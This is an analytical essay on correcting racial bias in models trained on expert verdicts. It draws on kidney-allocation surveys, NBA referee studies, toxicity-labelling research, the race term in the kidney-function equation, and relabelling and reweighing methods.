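The method's philosophical basis is the ideal observer, a figure Roderick Firth described in 1951. Roughly, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if ideal observers would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg require these observers to be informed, rational and impartial, and they treat the observers' disapproval as evidence that an act is wrong, not as what makes it wrong. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu propose an observer that is as disinterested and consistent as Firth's but takes the user's own principles and values into account. The argument for correction needs something like this version, because we would learn nothing about what the experts hold from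 an observer with its own principles.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg generalise the "Marshall Hypothesis" to estimate what an ideal observer would say. Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, argued in the 1970s that Americans knew little about the death penalty and would find it unacceptable if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming this. They would apply the same approach to kidney allocation, giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. They would also vary the number of features that differ between patients, from three to nine, to detect confusion. They had not tested all of these ideas when they wrote.

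Racial bias doesn't fit this pattern as neatly as ignorance does. Someone who changes her mind about the death penalty after reading the evidence knows what changed it and can say whether it was a good reason, but someone who never saw the patient's race can't judge its effect on her verdict in this way. Hiding race removes its direct influence on the verdict but provides no evidence that the participant would prefer the result. It also makes her more impartial by withholding information, which is harmless if race is irrelevant to the decision but could do harm if race is relevant.

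### What people say about race

In Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's preliminary results, the vast majority of participants agreed that race should not influence who gets a kidney. They said the same of gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Almost all agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success should count, but they disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependants.

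These results come from a survey that was still in progress. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give no percentages for race and warn that a different sample might answer differently. Skorburg and colleagues, summarising the same survey, describe the views of laypeople. The survey is therefore weak evidence about transplant surgeons and even weaker evidence about admissions officers. Some doctors also defend the deliberate use of race in medicine.

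People may also give the answer they think the researcher expects, since they give up nothing by saying in a survey that race shouldn't count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's partial reply is that people criticise one another's moral judgements as biased even while failing to apply the standard to themselves, so outsiders have not imposed the standard on them. This is good evidence that people accept the norm in public, but weaker evidence that they accept it privately.

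Some judges probably don't accept that race should be excluded as a factor. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) measured the beliefs of people who rated the toxicity of text, including text in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans use. According to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. *Annotators with Attitudes* also found that a popular toxicity detector's scores for anti-Black language matched those raters' judgements better than other raters' judgements.

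Probably not all of these raters would disown the pattern if they saw it. When developers correct a model towards "the consensus", they bring it closer to the majority of raters and further from the rest. They may be right to do so, either because the minority is wrong or because the institution has a rule against racial preference, but they can't then claim that every rater would endorse the correction.

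### Whether race is what moves the verdicts

A model can show that verdicts differ by race even when the judges are responding to another factor, one they would openly defend. For example, *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (Pope, Price and Wolfers, 2014) reports that in the 2003–2006 National Basketball Association seasons, crews of three white referees called 4.67 fouls per 48 minutes on white players and 4.23 on Black players. Pope and colleagues attributed this difference, which could be mistaken for bias against white players, to the different roles that white and Black players tend to have on court.

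They looked instead at whether the gap changed with the referees' race. White players received 0.73 more fouls than Black players when no referee was white, but 0.44 more when all three were. Players' roles don't easily explain that change, because the same players face different crews. In their main analysis, Pope and colleagues also controlled for the identity of each player and referee.

Few records of expert verdicts allow this comparison, and researchers can run a paired test only when someone can alter the files. Without either, they have to assume something about what the correct verdicts are. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained models on tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One model flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. On a much larger collection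 of unlabelled tweets, the models flagged African American English more than twice as often as white-aligned English. To count that as bias, Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. The assumption is reasonable, but they acknowledge that checking it would take a deep understanding of the social norms around profane speech.

The problem is harder in kidney allocation. Almost everyone considers time on the waiting list relevant, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that some patients have waited longer only because better doctors diagnosed them earlier. If white patients have better access to those doctors, a judge who rewards waiting time will favour white patients for a reason she can state and defend. Setting the weight on race to zero would leave that advantage in place. Closing the whole racial gap would remove it, but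 would also override a principle the judge holds.

### How often people repeat their own judgements

Verdicts can also conflict with a principle because they are partly noise. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session, with the layout varied to make them harder to recognise.

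The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. Participants departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time on three controversial pairs of patients, compared with 1% or less on three easy pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed their answer. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because the unusual answers to controversial pairs took longer than the usual ones. People changed their answers most often when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

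Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair of patients 6–20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced. Models of individuals made more errors for the least consistent group than for the most consistent, and with one common method the gap was 16 percentage points. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they believed or getting tired, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that we can't tell which from choices alone. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study, also questions whether people have the stable, well-defined preferences that these models assume.

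Both repeated-choice studies used laypeople, and neither included race among the patients' features. Still, their figures give an idea of how much evidence it takes to show that race influences a particular judge. If a surgeon with no racial bias gives yes-or-no verdicts on 400 hard cases, each once with a white patient and once with a Black patient, and departs from his usual answer 13% of the time, his two verdicts on a case will disagree 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 22.6% of the time. That is about 90 of the 400 pairs. On average, half of these will favor the white patient and half the Black patient, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of nearly 5 percentage points, in either direction, between his rates of yes verdicts for white and Black patients.

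The economists found average gaps of only 2 or 3 points among American employers. A bias that small would be hard to detect in a model of one surgeon's judgements, though a model of a hundred surgeons could reveal it. This is a problem for the 3 a.m. example, in which the model learns from one surgeon's choices in "hundreds of conflicts".

Noise in the verdicts gives some support to siding with the principle, because a verdict that might have gone the other way a few days later is a poor guide to what the judge believes. But the stability of the principle is also untested, since the kidney studies repeated only the choices between patients, not the question of whether race should count.

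### Whether the principle or the verdict should give way

Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's name for the state in which a person's principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. People reach it by working back and forth between the two, revising whichever seems less secure. In the narrow version they consider only their own principles and judgements, and in the wide version they also consider rival theories and the arguments for them. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that their adviser would help people with both. In either version, people who find that a principle conflicts with a judgement still have to decide which to change.

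An expert might say that the number of children a patient has shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, yet keep choosing parents. When she notices this, she may well decide that her principle was wrong, because she thinks she has a good reason for her choices. In that case, correcting a model of her judgements to match the original principle would make it follow a view she has rejected.

Race is probably different because the judge has no such reason to offer. She didn't know that race was influencing her, and she can't defend it when she finds out. If that is right, the argument applies to hidden influences that people can't justify, but not to every conflict between people's stated principles and their choices. Developers who always side with the stated principle will therefore sometimes be wrong.

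Reflection could also change the experts' principle about race. A judge who began with "race should not count" might learn that Black patients had joined the waiting list later because of worse access to doctors, and decide that race should count slightly in their favour. Both "race should not count" and "race should not count against anyone" rule out the panel's 40 wrongful rejections, but only the second allows this adjustment. Setting the weight on race to zero assumes that the experts would settle on the stricter principle.

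### What judges do when they learn about the bias

Researchers can test some of this by drawing judges' attention to race or to bias and seeing how they respond. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. A control group saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to think of dialect as a proxy for the writer's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the writer's likely race. Everyone said whether each tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

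Workers in the control group answered 42.5% of the time that a tweet in African American English could offend somebody. The figure was 33.1% among workers who were shown the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those who considered race. On a scale from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes", the average was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in each of the other two. Ratings of whether the tweet offended the workers themselves were significantly lower only in the group that considered race, at 0.25 compared with 0.33 in the control group.

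Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' wish not to seem prejudiced might have affected their answers. The experiment also compared different people, so nobody reconsidered a verdict after learning of a bias in it. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cautions that this kind of prompt can encourage raters' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

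This result is a problem for the advice to withhold race. Knowing more about race made these workers more lenient because they used it to interpret the words. A phrase that is a greeting between Black speakers can be an insult from an outsider. If the workers' second thoughts are better, they endorse something like "don't penalise people for their dialect", and following that rule requires knowing about the dialect. Race is unlikely to help anyone interpret a kidney patient's waiting time, so withholding it may suit transplant decisions but not content moderation.

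Pope and colleagues studied professional referees over a much longer period. Price and Wolfers had earlier found that NBA players were called for more fouls by referees of another race. Their analysis reached the front page of the New York Times in May 2007, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it. Pope and colleagues compared the seasons before and after this coverage, measuring how many more fouls a player was called for when all the referees were of another race than when they were all of his own.

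| Seasons | Extra fouls per 48 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2002 (the original study) | 0.182 | 0.062 |
| 2003–2006 (before the publicity) | 0.230 | 0.093 |
| 2007–2010 (after the publicity) | −0.0002 | 0.089 |

The original bias, about 4% of the average number of fouls, persisted until the publicity and then apparently disappeared. The evidence for this change is weaker than it appears from the table, since the drop of 0.230 has a standard error of 0.130 and is significant only at the 10% level. The estimate for the later seasons is also compatible with a remaining bias of about 0.17, nearly as large as the original. But a separate test on year-by-year estimates also found a break in 2007.

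Pope and colleagues looked for signs that the league had deliberately caused the change. The 11 of 66 regular referees who left or worked less had been no more biased than the rest, and the 12 new referees were no less biased than their colleagues. The share of games with mixed-race crews declined slightly after 2007, and league administrators said that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The 2014 paper concludes that referees most likely changed their own decisions once they knew about the bias. The abstract of the later journal version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* also lists institutional pressure and adjustments by players as possible causes.

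A referee who changes because he is ashamed of the pattern has rejected race as a factor on reflection, but one who changes because the whole country is watching may only have learned to avoid criticism. Mocan and Osborne-Christenson (2024), in *In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals*, give a reason to suspect that referees are avoiding criticism. They found no racial bias in the fouls that NBA referees called, but players were 27% more likely to get away with a foul if the referee was of their own race, an effect driven by Black referees. Referees adjusted from month to month only for wrongly called fouls, which Mocan and Osborne-Christenson note are more noticeable than missed ones.

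Pope and colleagues left open whether private feedback would work as well as publicity. In *Revealing Stereotypes*, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues tested private feedback on teachers in northern Italy, though for bias against immigrants, not specifically race. More than 1,300 teachers in about 100 schools took an Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair immigrant and native names with words such as "smart" and "lazy". In a randomly chosen half of the schools, teachers learned their scores shortly before end-of-semester grading, and in the other half shortly after. Teachers who learned their scores before grading gave immigrant students higher grades relative to native students, which narrowed the gap.

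In a second, online experiment, researchers gave about 200 teachers a general message about bias and also told half of them their own scores on the bias test. A few weeks later, the teachers graded ten student tests to which the researchers had randomly attached native or immigrant names. Seeing their scores made no difference on average. But teachers with strong stereotypes narrowed the gap between their grades for native and immigrant names only if they had seen their scores, and the effect came from those who were surprised by them. We would expect roughly this result if the teachers had been unaware of part of their bias and didn't want it once they knew. Psychologists dispute how well the bias test predicts behaviour, and earlier research found that people often react defensively to their scores, but these teachers still changed how they graded.

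Showing people a model of their own verdicts comes closest to the situation described in the argument for correction. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024) reports experiments of this kind, which one of the researchers also describes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*. In nine experiments, participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings, and the listings carried names that suggested a white or a Black host. The researchers then told participants about the possible bias and showed them either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings.

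Participants saw more bias in the algorithm's ratings than in their own, even when the "algorithm's" ratings were their own under a false label. They saw the influence of defensible features, such as star ratings, equally in both, so they weren't simply judging algorithms more harshly. In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and they made more corrections when they believed the ratings came from an algorithm.

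So people who can see the influence of race in a set of verdicts tend to reject it, as the argument requires. But the researchers had told participants that the feature was a source of bias, which made the decent response obvious. Participants also found it easier to blame the algorithm than themselves. Someone who corrects "the algorithm's" bias may still believe that his own judgements were fine, in which case he would not see the corrected model as closer to his views.

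### Which corrected verdicts the experts would accept

Even a sincere and stable belief that race should not count does not determine what the correction should be. The panel could satisfy it by shortlisting 50% of each group, 30% of each, or any share in between. If places are unlimited, the panel's principle that deserving applicants should get through decides the share, and the 40 rejected Black applicants are added to the shortlist without anyone being removed.

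If the panel has only 460 places, equal treatment means shortlisting 46% of each group, or 368 white and 92 Black applicants. Compared with the panel's own list, 32 more Black applicants get through and 32 deserving white applicants don't. A panel member who agrees that race should not have counted may still hesitate to turn those 32 white applicants down. Kidney allocation always involves this trade-off, because giving a kidney to a different patient takes it from someone else. None of these experiments asked judges to approve a correction that would leave some people worse off. Developers who want to claim the experts' endorsement would need to show them the decisions that would change, in both directions, and ask whether they approve.

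## When professionals use race on purpose

The argument from reflection works best when experts didn't know that race was affecting their verdicts. But medical experts have often put race into their formulas openly and given reasons for it. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, an overview by an American health policy organisation, lists calculators for heart disease and lung function among the tools that adjust their results for race. The equation that estimates kidney function is an especially useful case because researchers can check its estimates against direct measurements and have followed what happened after American doctors dropped its race term, the number that changed the result for Black patients.

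### What the race term did

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, which is how much fluid the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. A rate of 90 or more is normal. Measuring it directly means injecting a tracer and collecting timed urine samples, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. For a woman whose creatinine is above 0.7 mg/dL, the standard American equation from 2009 was:

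estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.7)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 × 1.159 if Black

Two women, one white and one Black, are both 55 and have a creatinine of 2.8. The equation gives an estimate of 18 for the white woman and 21 for the Black woman. American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or lower, so only the white woman qualifies. The equation fails this paired test because it was designed to use race.

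The developers adjusted for race because, in their data, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. Without a race term, the equation would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function. The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised Black patients' estimates by 21%, and its 2009 successor raised them by 16%. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) quote the original justification, that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", and call it a misconception.

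The muscle explanation could be wrong even though the difference in creatinine is real. The difference appeared again in the data behind the 2009 equation, in which 2,601 of the 8,254 participants were Black. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people of African ancestry. If these variants are part of the cause, the race term was a rough substitute for a genetic test, and it raised the estimates for Black patients whether or not they carried the variants.

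The developers fitted the equation to measured kidney function, not to doctors' judgements. But doctors used its estimates to decide whom to refer, and a model trained on those referrals would learn to refer Black patients at higher creatinine levels than white patients. Seeing this pattern would not have embarrassed the doctors, since they could have pointed to the published equation.

### Did it delay transplants?

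Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, estimated the delay by recalculating old test results. For 1,616 Black adults with kidney disease whose estimates started at 20 or above, they worked out when each estimate would have fallen below 20 with and without the race term. Removing the term increased the number of people who reached the threshold during the study from 462 to 589 and shortened the median time to reach it from 13.9 years to 12.0.

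Those 1.9 years were a delay only if the estimates without the race term were closer to the truth. Otherwise, removing the term would have given patients a head start. Zelnick and colleagues also had direct measurements for 311 Black participants with poor kidney function. On average, estimates with the race term were 3.1 points too high and estimates without it were 1.7 points too low, which seemed to favour removing it.

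Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates and the CKD-EPI Equation*, replied that this comparison was misleading. Selecting people for a low measured value picks up many whose measurement is low for their creatinine level, and the estimates for these people will be too high whatever their race. Hsu and colleagues found that, among participants in the same cohort selected this way, estimates were too high by 4.0 points for Black participants and 3.2 for everyone else. When they grouped people by their estimates instead, the average error for Black participants with low estimates was 0.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. They concluded that deleting the race term would introduce bias.

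Hsu and colleagues seem to be right about the method, because a doctor making a referral sees the estimate, not the measurement. Another result from Zelnick and colleagues also favours the old equation. When they estimated kidney function from cystatin C, a different substance in the blood whose equation needs no race term, 448 people reached the threshold, about as many as with the old equation and its race term.

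### Why the task force dropped it

A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology spent ten months on the question. It considered 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five, according to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases*. In 2021 it recommended an equation that researchers had refitted to the original data without race.

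Researchers had tested the main candidate equations on 4,050 people with direct measurements, 579 of them Black. The table gives each equation's median error and the share of Black participants whose estimate was within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Black estimates within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% |
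| 2009, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% |
| 2021, with cystatin C added, without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% |

The old equation made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, so some of the delay was probably real. Refitting the equation without race reversed the direction of the error for Black participants but barely changed its size. It also increased the error for everyone else, so the gap between the two groups' errors grew from about 3 points to about 7.5. Whether the refitted equation is less accurate for Black patients depends on the measure, since slightly more of their estimates fell within 30% of the true value.

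Deleting the race term from the kidney equation without refitting produced the largest error in the table. Deletion works perfectly in the panel example because the panel's weight on race was purely a penalty. In the kidney equation, however, the weight offset a difference in creatinine, and that difference remained after the weight was removed.

*Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, another study by Hsu's group, similarly found that leaving race out of creatinine equations made them more biased and less accurate, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine. Including race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C.

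The task force's summary in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* gives four reasons for choosing the refitted equation: it doesn't include race, its developers used diverse data, its possible harms don't fall disproportionately on one group, and every laboratory could adopt it immediately. The summary doesn't list greater accuracy as a reason. The task force also called for wider use of cystatin C. If more laboratories had routinely offered that test, it would have avoided most of the conflict.

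Under the 2021 equation, both 55-year-old women have an estimate of 19 and qualify. But an estimate that is too low can also harm a patient, for example if a doctor withholds a drug because it is unsafe for people with weak kidneys, and one that is too high can hide disease. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues for keeping the race term partly on these grounds, and cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease under the new equation. He also argues that the old equation treated the races equally in the sense that matters, because it led to the same recommendation for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function.

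*CYSTATIN C* reports that the federation of European laboratories, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation without the Black adjustment because fewer Black people live in Europe. This keeps the estimates accurate for most Europeans, but if the American results also hold in Europe, it gives Black Europeans the largest error of any option in the table. However, *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* describes the value of race adjustment outside the United States as unclear.

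### What happened to the waiting lists

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned race-based estimates of kidney function in transplantation from 27 July 2022. The ban helped new patients but not those who had already joined the list late, so OPTN gave hospitals a year from 5 January 2023 to search the records of every Black patient on their kidney lists. If an old test would have qualified a patient earlier under a race-neutral equation, the hospital had to apply to have the lost waiting time restored.

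Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared the trend in transplants before and after the policy began, using records of 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black, from January 2022 to June 2025. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then declined slowly. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at the start and then showed the same slow decline. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received a median credit of 1.7 years. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney by the end of the study.

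The policy may have slightly reduced transplants for patients of other races, although a commentary published with the study took the results to suggest that it had not harmed them. With a fixed supply of kidneys, 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 Black listings would mean roughly 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for everyone else, because the other group is more than twice as large. A loss of that size is harder to detect than the gain, and the rising total number of transplants could have hidden it.

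The credit also missed many Black patients. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings received it in the first year, with large differences between hospitals. Some of the rest had never lost any time, because their kidney disease came to light only when their kidneys failed. Others had lost time but couldn't prove it. At a large Chicago hospital, Obayemi and colleagues found that 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients got credit, while 104 had no qualifying test result in the hospital's records. Insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation did not differ significantly between those who got credit and those who didn't, although the sample was small and patients with worse access to care might be expected to have fewer old tests on file.

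### Three roles race can play

A model trained on experts' past judgements may give race the same weight whether the experts were prejudiced, adjusting a blood test result for race, or making up for an earlier wrong. The case for removing that weight depends on the reason for it, which developers can't tell from the weight alone.

Professionals can treat race itself as a reason for their verdict, as the invented panel does when it rejects deserving applicants because they are Black. Removing that influence doesn't require a study of accuracy, because the objection is that race shouldn't count at all. Most people in the kidney-allocation survey agreed with this in principle, and judges who privately disagree rarely defend their view in public.

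Race can instead be a proxy for something else, as in the kidney equation. The case for keeping it is strongest when it makes verdicts more accurate for the people it affects and nobody can yet measure the underlying factor. Sometimes that factor is how complete the patient's records are, rather than anything in their body. Suppose that a tenth of patients, Black and white alike, have a close relative who had bowel cancer, and that their own risk is 10%, compared with 2% for everyone else. Files record every such relative for white patients but only half for Black patients. If no family history is on file, a white patient's risk is 2% and a Black patient's is 2.4%, because one in 19 of these Black patients has an affected relative whom nobody recorded.

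If four-fifths of the patients are white, a model without race will estimate both risks at about 2.1%. A clinic that offers screening at 2.2% or above would miss Black patients who should have been invited. If the model included race, the clinic would invite them. Race helps here because it indicates how badly the clinic keeps its records, so better records would make it unnecessary.

The usual argument for removing race as information is that a better measure exists or that race is too crude. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* notes concerns about multiracial patients, to whom the old equation applied either the whole adjustment or none. The Digital Medicine Society, which advises on removing race from clinical tools, responds to worries about lost precision by recommending more relevant individual factors instead of broad racial categories. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic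 Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) looks for such factors by fitting models with individual measurements in place of race, then comparing them with race-adjusted models on both familiar and unfamiliar populations. The researchers tried this method on lung function, using data from 156,526 people in a British database and 3,367 in American surveys.

Williams and Hsu's group would both want evidence that a replacement works before removing race from a tool, although Hsu and colleagues share the long-term goal of needing race less. Obayemi and colleagues put more weight on the harm of waiting. Which patients benefit from a race term also varies between tools. The heart-risk calculator in KFF's list gives Black patients a higher estimated risk than others with the same other risk factors, which makes doctors more likely to offer them statins. Someone who objects to race terms only because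 they deny Black patients treatment would have no reason to remove that one. Even so, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties have moved away from race-based tools.

Finally, professionals can use race to offset a known disadvantage. OPTN does this with the waiting-time credit, which it offers only to Black candidates. The American Medical Association has called for strategies to redress the harm done by race-based algorithms, and Medical Xpress (2024) connects that call with a growing movement for "reparative approaches". Anyone who believes that race should never count, even to repair a past use of race, would have to reject the credit. The law also limits how far institutions can use race in this way.

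The credit is easier to defend than most such measures because each patient must show a test result and regains only the waiting time lost because of the old equation. OPTN could have offered it to anyone whose estimate the race term raised and reached nearly the same people without mentioning race. A fixed bonus for every Black candidate would be much harder to justify, because it would also go to people who had lost no time. A model trained on transplant decisions from these years would probably learn something closer to the fixed bonus, unless its developers also gave it the old test results.

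## Correcting the training data by relabelling and reweighting

If the developers of a verdict-trained model have investigated the panel's racial gap and concluded that prejudice caused it, they can correct the 1,000 past verdicts before training a new model on them. Relabelling replaces the verdicts that seem wrong. Reweighting keeps every verdict but makes some cases count more than others in training.

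### Relabelling

The panel's 40 mistakes are all among the 140 Black applicants it rejected, so a reviewer who knew that could skip the other 860 files. Real developers have to guess where the mistakes are, but they still save a lot of work by starting with the cases that bias most likely affected.

But reviewing only one group's rejections can favour that group's undeserving applicants. If the reviewers mistakenly approve one undeserving applicant in ten, they will add 10 undeserving Black applicants to the 40 deserving ones, while the 400 undeserving white applicants are not reviewed again. Including some white applicants' files in the review, and hiding the first verdict, would show how often the reviewers overturn rejections in general.

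The reviewers also need to be less biased than the original judges. This matters a lot when detecting abusive language, because labellers often mistake African American English for abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so switching between those datasets would not have avoided the problem.

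Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, tested relabelling on a dataset of about 86,000 tweets. They used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in African American English that labellers had marked as toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, on the assumption that equivalent tweets in the two dialects deserve the same label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%.

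A model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. On a separate set of tweets by people who had reported their own race, the model had flagged tweets by Black authors at a rate 5.4 percentage points higher than tweets by white authors, and relabelling cut this gap to 3.7 points. None of the other methods Zhou and colleagues tried, which filtered the data or changed the training procedure, did as well on either measure. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of toxic tweets it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 92.3 to 91.6. This loss may not be real, because the test labels contained the same kind of bias as the original training labels.

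Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84% of the changes. At that rate, roughly 150 of the 954 changes were mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 this way outside research, and recommend recruiting speakers of African American English or experts as labellers. They would have to read about a tenth of the dataset to review every tweet GPT-3 rewrote. That is manageable for tweets, but rereading a tenth of a hospital's records could take specialists months.

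Developers can also relabel without any reviewers. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method they call massaging. It starts by training a model on the biased labels and using it to rank the cases. The developers then change the highest-ranked rejected Black applicants to a yes and the lowest-ranked shortlisted white applicants to a no, in equal numbers, until the selection rates match. The number of pairs to change is:

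gap × Black applicants × white applicants / all applicants

For the panel, the number of pairs to swap is 0.20 × 200 × 800 / 1,000, or 32, the same exchange that a limit of 460 places would require. Massaging equalises the selection rates at 46%, but even if all 32 promoted applicants are deserving, the data still contains 40 wrong labels, of which 8 now belong to Black applicants and 32 to white applicants.

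### Classic reweighing

Kamiran and Calders considered massaging intrusive because it changes labels, and offered reweighing as an alternative. Each case gets a weight that depends on its racial group and its label:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of applicants who would have that combination of race and verdict if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. A fifth of the applicants are Black and the panel shortlisted 46% of all applicants, so we'd expect 9.2% of applicants to be both Black and shortlisted. Only 6% are, so each Black shortlisted applicant gets a weight of 9.2/6, or 1.53.

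| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, shortlisted | 60 | 1.53 | 92 |
| Black, rejected | 140 | 0.77 | 108 |
| White, shortlisted | 400 | 0.92 | 368 |
| White, rejected | 400 | 1.08 | 432 |

The fitting procedure penalises the model for each label it gets wrong, and developers multiply each penalty by the case's weight. A model given only race as input will now score both groups at 46%, since 92 is 46% of 200 and 368 is 46% of 800.

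Developers need to know each applicant's race to compute the weights, but the finished model doesn't need it. In the district example, deleting race without reweighing left a gap of 8.6 points. If developers apply the weights first and then train on district alone, the weighted share of shortlisted applicants is 46% both in district D and elsewhere, so the gap disappears. White residents of D no longer lose out either. Reweighing fixes both problems completely only because the panel ignored addresses.

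Some researchers use the same name for a different operation. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a study of software that outlines the heart in scans, weighted Black and white patients only by the size of their group. That can help if a model performs badly because it was trained on few Black patients, but it can't correct biased verdicts. If every Black applicant in the panel's data counted four times, there would be the equivalent of 240 acceptances and 560 rejections, and their acceptance rate would still be 30%. Changing that rate requires giving acceptances and rejections different weights.

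### Jiang and Nachum's fair labels

Classic reweighing makes race and verdict unrelated in the data, without any account of how the verdicts became biased. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) derive the weights from such an account. They assume that an unobserved fair label function gives the probability that a case should receive a yes. They also assume that the judges tried to follow this function but were biased, so their labels come from the function closest to it that has a certain amount of bias.

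They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the fair probability of a yes is *p* and the judges' probability is *q*, then:

KL = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

The divergence is zero when a judge's probability of saying yes matches the fair probability. If the fair probability is 50%, a judge who says yes 45% of the time has a divergence of 0.005, and one who says yes 30% of the time has a divergence of 0.082. The second judge is four times as far from 50%, but the divergence is about sixteen times as large. Because the divergence grows faster than the distance, judges who stay as close as possible to the fair function will spread their bias over both groups.

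The method also needs a number, *c*, for how much each answer contributes to the bias. If fairness means equal selection rates, *c* is 0 for every no. For a yes, *c* is −1 if the applicant is white and 1/(Black share of applicants) − 1 if the applicant is Black. In the panel example, where 20% of applicants are Black, a Black applicant's yes has a *c* of 1/0.2 − 1 = 4. The average of *c* over all applicants is zero exactly when the two groups' selection rates are equal.

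To find the closest function with a given bias, Jiang and Nachum minimise the average KL divergence while holding the average contribution fixed. The standard technique is to add the contribution, multiplied by an unknown number *λ*, to the divergence and set the derivative to zero. The solution is:

judges' probability ∝ fair probability × e^(−*λc*)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities of yes and no have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. Rearranging the formula recovers the fair labels from the biased ones:

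fair probability ∝ judges' probability × e^(*λc*)

Developers can make this correction with weights alone. A case with a yes label gets the weight e^(*λc*)/(1 + e^(*λc*)), using the value of *c* for a yes, and a case with a no label gets 1/(1 + e^(*λc*)). These weights multiply the odds of a yes by e^(*λc*).

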